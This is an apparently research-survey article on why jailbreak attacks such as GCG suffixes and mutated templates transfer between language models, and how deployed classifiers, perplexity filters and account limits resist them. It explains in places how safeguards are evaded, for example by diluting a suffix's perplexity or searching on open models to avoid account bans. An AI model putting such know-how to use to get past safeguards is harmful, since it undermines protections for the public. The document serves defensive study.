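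## Why attacks transfer between some models and not others

Open models are better than closed ones for studying why jailbreaks transfer, because researchers can read their activations, retrain them and repeat a search as often as they like. The two main explanations from this work are that attacks transfer between models because the models share internal representations, and that attacks fail to transfer because the search overfits the model it runs on.

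### Two explanations and what they predict

Language models learn the same task from much the same text, so they may represent text in similar ways. If so, a suffix that makes one model treat a harmful request as harmless should do the same to others. Xu and colleagues give roughly this explanation, attributing transfer to "unaligned" regions of internal activity that models share.

Overfitting means learning accidental features of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. A jailbreak search can overfit to its source model in the same way. GCG selects the string with the lowest loss on one set of weights, so that string may depend on quirks of those weights.

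If shared representations explain transfer, making two models more alike should increase it, and attacks that work strongly on the source model should also work better on other models. If overfitting limits transfer, further optimization on the source should eventually stop improving results on other models, and the finished strings should be fragile. Zou and colleagues' GCG run fits the overfitting account, since transfer to closed models peaked partway through while the loss on the source models kept falling.

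Both explanations can be true. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) describes transfer as an overlap between two sets. Let F_A be all the inputs that jailbreak model A and F_B all those that jailbreak model B. Only inputs in both sets transfer, and a search on A finds only some of F_A. If S is the part it finds, then

transfer rate = |S ∩ F_B| / |S|

Suppose 1,000 strings jailbreak model A, and 300 of them also jailbreak model B. If a search is equally likely to find any of the 1,000, about 30% of the strings it finds will transfer to B. If it mostly finds a group of 100 strings that exploit quirks of A, and only 5 of those work on B, its transfer rate will be about 5%. Shared representations increase the number of strings that work on both models, while overfitting to A makes the search less likely to find them.

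### How a suffix moves a model away from refusal

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for measurable properties of the suffixes that transfer. They compared a model's activation at the end of the prompt with and without the suffix. Let a be the activation for the request alone, b the activation with the suffix, and r the model's refusal direction. Then

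suffix push = a · r − b · r

orthogonal shift = ‖b⊥ − a⊥‖

where a⊥ and b⊥ are what remains of a and b after removing the part along r. Push is how far the suffix moves the model away from refusal, and orthogonal shift is how far it moves the model in all other directions.

For example, suppose activations have two numbers, r is (1, 0), and the request alone gives (3, 1).

| Activation with the suffix | Push | Orthogonal shift |
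|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 3 − 3 = 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| (1, 4) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

Ball and colleagues also measured refusal connectivity, a · r, which is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without a suffix. It is 3 in this example.

Running GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. Trying every suffix on the other 99 requests then gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. A language model judged the responses, and a person who checked 2,000 of its labels agreed with 98.65% of them.

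The table shows how well each property predicted success in a regression that included all three. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of a jailbreak when that property rises by one standard deviation.

| | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
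| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

A coefficient of 3.05 multiplies the odds by about 21, which would raise a 1% chance of success to about 18%. Push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity was a stronger predictor. Orthogonal shift predicted success on all four models when tested alone, but its effect became small or negative once the regression included push. This is probably because suffixes that have a large push also tend to shift activations in other directions.

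Similarity in meaning between two requests did little to predict whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. It explained less than 5% of the variation in success on any model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

These results describe successful transfer better than they explain it. Push is measured just before the reply begins, so a large push is already close to a failure to refuse. Measuring push also doesn't show why a suffix developed on one model would push a different model away from refusal. Most of the data concern transfer between requests on the same model, and the regressions on transfer between models covered only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5.

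In that pair, suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2, the more robust model, to Qwen2.5 than the other way round. Push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but too few suffixes succeeded from Qwen to Llama to find any significant effect. Xu and colleagues suggested a similar asymmetry. However, Qwen2.5 was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes, so the asymmetry may only show that Qwen2.5 is easy to jailbreak.

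To test whether push causes success, Ball and colleagues then changed what the search rewards. They used Llama 3.2 and 20 requests that it didn't answer without a suffix. With ordinary GCG, only 552 of 40,000 suffix-request pairs (1.4%) succeeded, even though the pairs included each suffix with the request it was optimized for. Rewarding push raised the rate to as much as 2.1%. In a smaller test, rewarding orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to as much as 2.7%. Some settings lowered success, and each best figure is the highest of six, so the gains are probably overstated.

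They also had a language model reword the requests. Versions that activated the refusal direction more strongly were slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Both experiments support a causal role for the refusal direction, but the effects are much weaker than the regression coefficients might suggest.

### Making two models more alike

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* studies transfer between 20 open-weight models using 33 jailbreak attacks. An attack was more likely to transfer when it worked strongly on the source model and when the two models represented harmless prompts similarly. The second result suggests that transfer depends on more than similar safety training.

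The researchers then increased similarity directly through distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. They used three pairs of models from different families and trained each student on its teacher's answers, all of them to harmless instructions. They also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep its safeguards.

Similarity rose quickly in all three pairs, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked strongly on the student also became more likely to work on the teacher. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed one model and saw transfer increase.

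Similar representations may not have caused the transfer, however. Training on the teacher's answers also changes how the student writes, and the two models might share weaknesses for that reason. Similarity leveled off early in training, while transfer followed a somewhat different curve. The researchers suggest that the curves differ because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

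They also warn that weak judges inflate measured transfer. A prompt that merely confuses a new model can produce an empty jailbreak, in which the model doesn't refuse but gives no useful answer, and a weak judge may count this as a success. They therefore used a judge based on StrongREJECT.

### When similarity fails to predict transfer

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found a more complicated relationship between similarity and transfer. They compared models with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange the same prompts in similar patterns. For each pair of prompts, K₁ is the dot product of their activations in one model, after subtracting the average activation, and K₂ is the same quantity in the other model. Then

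CKA = Σ K₁K₂ / √(Σ K₁² · Σ K₂²)

with each sum running over all pairs of prompts. A score of 1 means the patterns match and 0 means they are unrelated. CKA can compare models whose activations have different lengths, because it uses only relationships between prompts.

The rank correlation between models' similarity, as measured by CKA, and the transfer of GCG suffixes was 0.91 for pairs from the same family but −0.34 for pairs from different families, where more similar models tended to share slightly fewer jailbreaks. Three other measures of similarity showed the same reversal. Differences in how well models resist attack could hide the effect of similarity across families, but anyone claiming that similar models generally share jailbreaks would need to explain this result.

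Wertheizer and colleagues also tried the opposite of distillation, training five models so that their activations on harmful requests no longer resembled those of another model. Attacks transferred from other models then succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on any of the five. Before this training, the rate on Mistral had been 36%.

This seems to confirm the shared-representation account, but the training also rewarded activations that pointed toward refusal. When the researchers trained a model only to differ from the other one, transfer fell to nearly zero, but training that strong also damaged the model's answers to harmless prompts. That damage alone could make the model resist many attacks.

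Wertheizer and colleagues also ran five attacks directly on each defended model, and success fell in 21 of the 25 combinations of attack and model. If the training had only made each model less like the others, a new search on the defended model should have worked about as well as before. The defense therefore seems to have also made the models harder to jailbreak in general.

Researchers can also measure how similar models are without seeing inside them. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared the text responses of 82 models from 24 providers, including closed models. Models that responded similarly tended to be similarly easy to jailbreak. Responses to harmless prompts predicted this about as well as responses to most kinds of harmful prompts.

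Helm and colleagues also found that defenses chosen for one model worked better on models that responded similarly, and that matching models by their responses worked slightly better than matching them by provider. But they didn't test whether a jailbreak developed on one model worked on similar models, and two models can be equally easy to break yet fail on different prompts.

### Attacks on text and attacks on activations

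Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why an attack on a model's input may transfer when an attack on its activations does not. They begin with a simple network:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A network computes the activation φ(x) from input x, and w turns that activation into an output. If a second network has the same activations and the same w, both rotated in the same way, the two networks give the same output for every input, so any input that fools one will fool the other.

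Now suppose an attacker adds the same change δ directly to both networks' activations instead of changing the input. The first network's output changes by w · δ, but the second's changes by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation between their activations. If w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, the first output changes by 1, but Qδ is (0, 1), so the second output doesn't change.

The effect is usually tiny in larger networks. For a random rotation and activations of H numbers, the average size of the effect on the second network, relative to the first, is about

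√(2 / (πH))

With H = 4,096, as in the smaller Llama models, this is about 1.2%. The change is also as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that go into the model in place of words. Soft prompts developed on one model rarely worked on independently trained models, even when they worked well on the original model. They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved 13 versions of it. Soft prompts transferred well among these versions, often with no loss of success.

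The activations of the 13 versions pointed in nearly the same directions, with average cosine similarities above 0.9. Independently trained models had similarities below 0.05, although some pairs had CKA scores as high as 0.99. CKA compares the dot products between prompts' activations, which rotation leaves unchanged, so two rotated copies of a network get a perfect score. A high CKA score therefore doesn't mean that a change to one model's activations will have the same effect in another.

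A GCG suffix is text, so each model converts it into its own activations. The same suffix could therefore push two models away from refusal even if their refusal directions are unrelated. For a suffix to transfer, the models must respond to it in similar ways, but they don't need to store information in the same coordinates.

Models that take both images and text show a similar contrast. Earlier studies had found that doctored images rarely transferred between such models. Gupta and colleagues developed text suffixes on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others. A single suffix's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target, and there was some sign that suffixes transferred better between models built on the same language model. Gupta and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of images to each model having its own component for converting images into activations, which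 makes an image behave more like a direct change to the activations than like text.

The theory covers networks that differ only by a simple transformation, but real models differ in many other ways. The soft prompts also varied widely in how well they worked on their own source models. Gupta and colleagues originally presented aligned activations as one condition that allows such attacks to transfer, and said there might be others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, calls alignment the deciding mechanism in its abstract.

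### Weaknesses that survive fine-tuning

Many companies build products by fine-tuning a public model, so their models start from weights an attacker can download. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuned models keep the original's weaknesses. The researchers fine-tuned each of eight public chat models on five ordinary tasks, including mathematics, programming and following instructions. GCG suffixes transferred best to a fine-tuned model when they were generated on its own base model rather than an unrelated one.

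The table compares prompts developed on the base model with prompts developed on each of its five fine-tuned versions. Each figure is an average over the five versions. The figures for base-model prompts count only those that worked on both the base model and the fine-tuned version.

| Base model | GCG, from the base | GCG, direct | AutoDAN, from the base | AutoDAN, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
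| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 29.6% | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 43.8% | 78.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 48.4% | 52.4% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 65.0% | 28.2% | 53.6% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 39.6% | 70.2% | 50.4% | 87.4% |

GCG suffixes developed on the base model succeeded against the fine-tuned models between about a third and just over half as often as suffixes developed directly on those models. The fine-tuned models had clearly inherited weaknesses, but even a modest change to the weights made many suffixes fail. Both explanations of transfer fit these results.

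Tan and colleagues also tried to predict which suffixes would transfer. They trained simple classifiers on the base model's activations and tested them on a fine-tuned version that the classifiers had not seen. For Llama 2 7B, classifiers using the deeper layers were right about 75% of the time. This may be no better than always predicting failure, which would be right 76% of the time if only 24% of the suffixes transferred, as in the table. The comparison depends on the mix of successes and failures in the test data. Accuracy did increase in deeper layers, which suggests that the activations contained some useful information.

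Whether a fine-tuned model inherits the original model's weaknesses also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. *Snare* (2026) describes a defense that retrains a model with a small set of added weights. Suffixes developed on the original model no longer worked on the retrained one. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning for a business task to remove such weaknesses, but training designed to remove them can help.

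### Evidence that searches overfit

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that overfitting is the main obstacle to transfer. They asked a model to describe the intent of a prompt, then removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called each token's share of the total change its perceived importance.

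In one example on the 7B version of Llama 2, a GCG suffix accounted for 63% of the perceived importance, and the request accounted for the rest. On the 13B version, the suffix's share fell to 35%, and the model refused. In a PAIR prompt, the share of the text around the request also fell, from 67% to 43%. Lin and colleagues concluded that the added text makes the harmful words less important to the source model, but that they regain importance in the larger model.

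Lin and colleagues then swapped the two halves of the GCG suffix and tried it on its source model. The suffix's share of importance fell from 63% to 40%, and the jailbreak failed. They take this as a sign that the suffix depends on a delicate interaction between its tokens and the model's weights.

The swap shows that the suffix is fragile, but not that the fragility is specific to the source model. Computer programs and most sentences also stop working when their parts change places, and the PAIR prompt lost influence when Lin and colleagues swapped the text before the request with the text after it. Evidence of overfitting would be a change that matters more on the source model than on others, or further optimization that improves success on the source while reducing it elsewhere. The decline in transfer late in Zou and colleagues' GCG run is closer to this kind of evidence.

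Lin and colleagues also compared how well GCG and PAIR prompts from Llama 2 7B worked on six other models. On AdvBench requests, GCG's success rate ranged from about 1% to 96%, while PAIR's stayed between 56% and 86%. They attribute the difference to PAIR's readable prompts, which depend less on any one model. But they judged success by keyword matching, which also counts responses that don't refuse but give no real help. Responses to PAIR's prompts averaged between 1.5 and 2.4 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, so many of those counted as successes may have contained little of use to an attacker.

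GCG did worst on the 13B version of Llama 2, the target most closely related to its source model. Meade and colleagues had also found that suffixes failed to transfer between these two models. Suffixes therefore may not transfer even within a model family, especially when the target is hard to jailbreak.

### Whether this covers mutated templates

Most of this evidence comes from GCG suffixes on small open models, but several results suggest that readable prompts rely more on what models have in common.

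*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that persona prompts transferred far more often than prompts that hide a request in a cipher. The researchers think this is because ordinary language draws on representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. Many of the handwritten templates that mutation programs start from also assign the model a persona.

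In the fine-tuning experiment, templates that AutoDAN's automated search developed on a base model kept between 39% and 79% of the success rate of templates developed directly on the fine-tuned version. AutoDAN kept a larger share than GCG on seven of the eight base models, all except Llama 2 7B. However, this comparison only covers transfer between closely related models, and AutoDAN uses the source model's probabilities to guide its search.

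Templates and suffixes may also affect a model in partly similar ways. The post *jailbreak steering generalization* recorded how each type of jailbreak, including personas, fictional settings and GCG suffixes, changed a model's activations. Steering the model with the change from one type helped prevent jailbreaks of other types. The experiment compared types of attack within each model and didn't test transfer between models.

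Other results suggest that suffix attacks and attacks written in ordinary language work differently. Wertheizer and colleagues trained models to be less similar in one layer, but this had little effect on TAP, which rewrites requests in ordinary language. On Llama 3, TAP's success rate fell only from 50% to 42%. The training may stop many suffixes without changing how the model responds to a convincing story.

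Readable text also doesn't guarantee transfer, as GPTFuzzer's poor results in Xu and colleagues' transfer test showed. A mutation program can overfit without gradients because it keeps whatever the judge accepts on one target. Over many rounds, this could favor wording that works only on that target. LLM-Fuzzer's three-model search was meant to reduce this risk.

A direct test would compare the original seeds with their mutated descendants on the source model and several others. If the descendants beat the seeds only on the source model, the search would have overfitted to it. If they beat the seeds on all the models, the search would have found a weakness that the models share. None of these studies made that comparison for GPTFuzzer or LLM-Fuzzer.

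## What these methods show about models in use today

Most of the experiments on transfer used models whose own training was the only obstacle to a harmful answer. Closed products in 2026 often have several other safeguards. Anthropic lists four kinds for Claude Fable 5: safety training, classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls and offline monitoring. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of firms that develop advanced AI models, also covers safeguards both in the model and in the system around it.

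These layers affect a black-box search differently from the reuse of an existing template or suffix, because a search has to send many prompts to the service, while reuse may take only one.

### Classifiers for prompts and replies

An input classifier checks whether to block a prompt. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends each prompt to the model and the defense at the same time and holds back the reply until the defense has finished its check. An attack succeeds only if the prompt passes the check and the model gives a harmful answer.

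This limits what an attacker can gain by repeating the same prompt. Suppose a template gets harmful answers to all 100 test requests from the model alone, but the classifier lets through only 4 of the resulting prompts. A classifier normally classifies the same text the same way every time, so even 200 attempts per request would get harmful answers to at most 4 requests unless the attacker changed the prompt.

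A mutation program changes the prompt, but when the classifier blocks a variant, the program gets no feedback on how the model would have responded. GPTFuzzer would discard that variant as it does a refused one, even if the model would have answered it. A search run on another model keeps templates that work on that model, without selecting for text that gets past this classifier.

An output classifier checks the model's reply, as the attacker's judge does, so the replies a search looks for are the ones the classifier should block. Disguising the request doesn't help against this layer unless the disguise also changes the reply, for example by putting it in code or another language.

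*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers also monitor the model's hidden reasoning, which can reveal that the model is about to comply even when its final answer is encoded. It also recommends small classifiers that read the model's activations. These classifiers can be harder to evade than text filters because they depend on how the model processes its reply, but they can miss attacks such as CodeAttack, which suppress the harmfulness signal. Another defense inside the model is to damp the attention that GCG suffixes exploit.

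Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-known defense of this kind. The company red-teamed them for thousands of hours and deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent several layers of defense that July. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested come from more than a year of work on such layers. They cite the classifiers' 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in their advice on activation monitors.

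### What classifiers cost ordinary users

A service could stop every jailbreak by blocking every prompt, so a low attack success rate is hard to interpret without the rate of false refusals. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work, such as scanning one's own systems.

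Yin and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on known attacks works well on similar attacks but can lag behind new ones, and that broadening its coverage tends to increase refusals of harmless requests.

Their own defense instead tries to detect disguised requests. One language model converts the prompt into a structured summary, another rebuilds the prompt from the summary alone, and a third checks whether anything important is missing, since a disguised request tends to lose content in this process. A separate check looks for harmful meaning in the original prompt, because a coherent role-play may be rebuilt intact.

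On Qwen2.5-72B, this defense cut CodeAttack's success rate from 15.2% to 0.1% and the rate on JailbreakBench prompts from 29.3% to 10.0%. It wrongly blocked 2.2% of ordinary requests in one test set and 1.6% in another. At 2%, a service that receives a million ordinary requests a day would wrongly block 20,000 of them.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced an index that measures the tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and rewards models that do both. The index combines four public evaluations with a test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

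### Filters for improbable text

A filter for improbable text looks at how the prompt is written, whatever it asks for. It uses an ordinary language model to calculate the text's perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens, and p is the probability of each one given those before it. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. In this invented example, each text has four tokens:

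| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable phrase | 20% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Gibberish suffix | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.1% | about 1,800 |

A filter that rejected anything above 100 would catch the suffix and let the phrase through. It works equally well whether the attacker computed the suffix on this model or another. It would also block nearly all the candidates from a search that produces gibberish, so the attacker would learn almost nothing from them.

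A perplexity filter is much less effective against template mutation. GPTFuzzer uses a language model to write its variants, and language models tend to write text that other language models find probable. AdvPrompter penalizes high perplexity directly. Its penalty R(s), divided by the number of tokens in the suffix, is the logarithm of the suffix's perplexity given the request.

Averaging can also hide a suffix. If 20 tokens with a perplexity of 1,800 follow 180 tokens with a perplexity of 4, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 7. A filter can check short stretches of text separately, but short stretches of program code, chemical names or misspelled words can look improbable too, and attackers have bypassed such filters.

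### Monitoring and limits on accounts

Each prompt in a search may look harmless enough to pass, but monitoring across conversations looks for patterns such as hundreds of similar prompts from one account. The service can then limit or close the account. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes an attacker's progress as a race between finding a vulnerable model and drawing the attention of security staff.

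LLM-Fuzzer averaged 225 queries per question on GPT-3.5. If a service closed accounts after 20 blocked prompts and blocked nearly every failed attempt, a search of that length would use up about 11 accounts. Searches with ECLIPSE and GASP would also use up accounts.

Account limits make transfer more useful to attackers, because they can search on an open model and send the target model only the finished template or suffix.

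The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that member firms have shared collections of jailbreaks with one another, so a company can block a string before anyone tries it on its model. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public prompts to work less well because companies patch them, so they took only the underlying techniques from public sources and wrote new versions. But not every company patches public jailbreaks, since Struppek and colleagues found that an old one worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

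### FAR.AI's test of four frontier models

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how uneven these safeguards are. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums. There are more than 100 million valid combinations of these techniques, so the researchers tested 1,000 that a program assembled at random and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer chose.

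They tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area. They tried those that worked on at least half on 24 new requests, and those that passed that round on all 72 requests in the area. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

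| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's sample was half the size of the random one, so the raw counts understate the expert's advantage. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%.

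The other two models could still have universal jailbreaks. Zero successes in 1,000 random trials is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.4%, which could mean hundreds of thousands of jailbreaks among more than 100 million combinations. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as estimates of what an attack would cost.

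The judge probably made the counts too low. It counted a response as a success only when three automated evaluators agreed. On 600 responses labeled by humans, it wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If those rates held for every combination, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75%.

Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

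### Which results come from automated search

FAR.AI's random sample came from an automated search that used neither template mutation nor suffix generation, and the program never used one result to choose the next combination. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out GCG and methods that adapt to the target's responses, because running such searches across all their requests would have cost too much. They expect these methods to be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be more vulnerable to an adaptive search than one would infer from their scores of zero.

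The attacks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* come from people. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public competitions with cash prizes, and its benchmarks use the jailbreaks that competitors find. Some competitors may have used programs to help them, but Gray Swan does not attribute any of its published figures to a particular automated method. The table gives the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards of each of three models with reports from November 2026.

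| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In a separate challenge from November 16 to 27, the break rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

These rates are per attempt, so they aren't comparable with the early results for AmpleGCG or LLM-Fuzzer. At 1.4% per attempt, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 76% chance of at least one success, but might lose the account long before finishing.

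Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every frontier model, though the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took about 10 minutes, which suggests that developers had focused their defenses on the misuse they considered most dangerous. The summary of the talk doesn't separate manual from automated work, so these times aren't evidence about automated search.

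*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested automated attacks on eight open-weight models. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model, which was two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. Anyone can run an open-weight model without the filters and account limits of a hosted service, so these rates are a poor guide to products that have those protections. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

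### How useful automated testing is to defenders

The best argument for automated testing is that a developer can run the same thousand prompts on every new version and see where it has improved or become weaker. In FAR.AI's tests of two versions of Grok, the expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer version had about as many as before or more, so a tester who checked only biology would have reported a clear improvement.

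There is less evidence for supporters' other hope, that programs will find weaknesses people miss. In FAR.AI's test, Grok and Gemini were weakest in nearly the same areas in the random and expert samples, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and area. The expert found stronger attacks on much the same weak points. GPTFuzzer beat its handwritten seeds, but nobody gave a skilled person the same number of attempts to improve them.

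Critics can fairly say that automated tests overstate the danger from old models and understate it for new ones. The highest success rates in the early papers came from models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so applying those rates to a current product would exaggerate its risk.

A low success rate on a new model can understate how vulnerable it is. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) point out that traditional methods may stop working once the target is more capable than the attacker, and they tested more than 600 pairs of models to study this gap. GPTFuzzer's 15% success rate on GPT-4o may be an example, since a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the variants. Attackers are also improving their tools, and the September CyberScoop podcast covered the use of reinforcement learning to train AI attackers.

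A successful attack in these tests is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a program finds a jailbreak and a person confirms that the answer is harmful, the model has a real weakness, however crude the program was. A failed search shows only that this particular program found nothing within its budget.

Developers can learn more from the same test than outsiders can, because they can see which layer stopped each prompt. Suppose the model answers 30% of the harmful prompts and an output classifier catches all of those answers. An outsider would see only an attack success rate of zero, while the developer could also see that the product relies on the classifier alone to block those answers.

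A jailbreak also remains useful after the developer fixes it. Timm and colleagues recommend turning such jailbreaks into reusable templates for future tests, and say a program could generate millions of variants as training data for safeguards. A classifier trained on many variants may recognize more than the original wording, but it may also cause the false refusals that Yin and colleagues warn about.

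### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Developers can't tell from an attack success rate which jailbreak to fix first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for this purpose, based on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

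Anthropic had published its own draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks by early July, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported. It covers similar ground and shows in more detail how such a rating can work. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on
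- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Evaluators can raise the final level if the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated level 0, even if it prevents every refusal.

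Breadth and ease of reuse are important when rating jailbreaks found by automated search. A template that works on many requests would score high on breadth, and someone with no special skill could reuse it by inserting a new request. A suffix that works on only one request would score low on breadth. But a generator that writes a new suffix for every request is a broad technique, so it would make more sense to rate the generator than its individual suffixes.

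Discoverability also depends on how much it costs to find a jailbreak. Anthropic gives the full score to a technique that is public or so easy to find that it might as well be public. FAR.AI's figure for finding a jailbreak with a program is $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber area. A jailbreak that cheap to find might get the full score even if nobody has published it.

A jailbreak's rating can fall without any change to the model. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before any other tool could find the flaw. Now that every scanner detects the flaw, it would add nothing to an attacker's abilities and would rate 0.

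Shared ratings could settle some of the arguments over how severe a reported jailbreak is, but they don't address when or whether companies fix it. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act.
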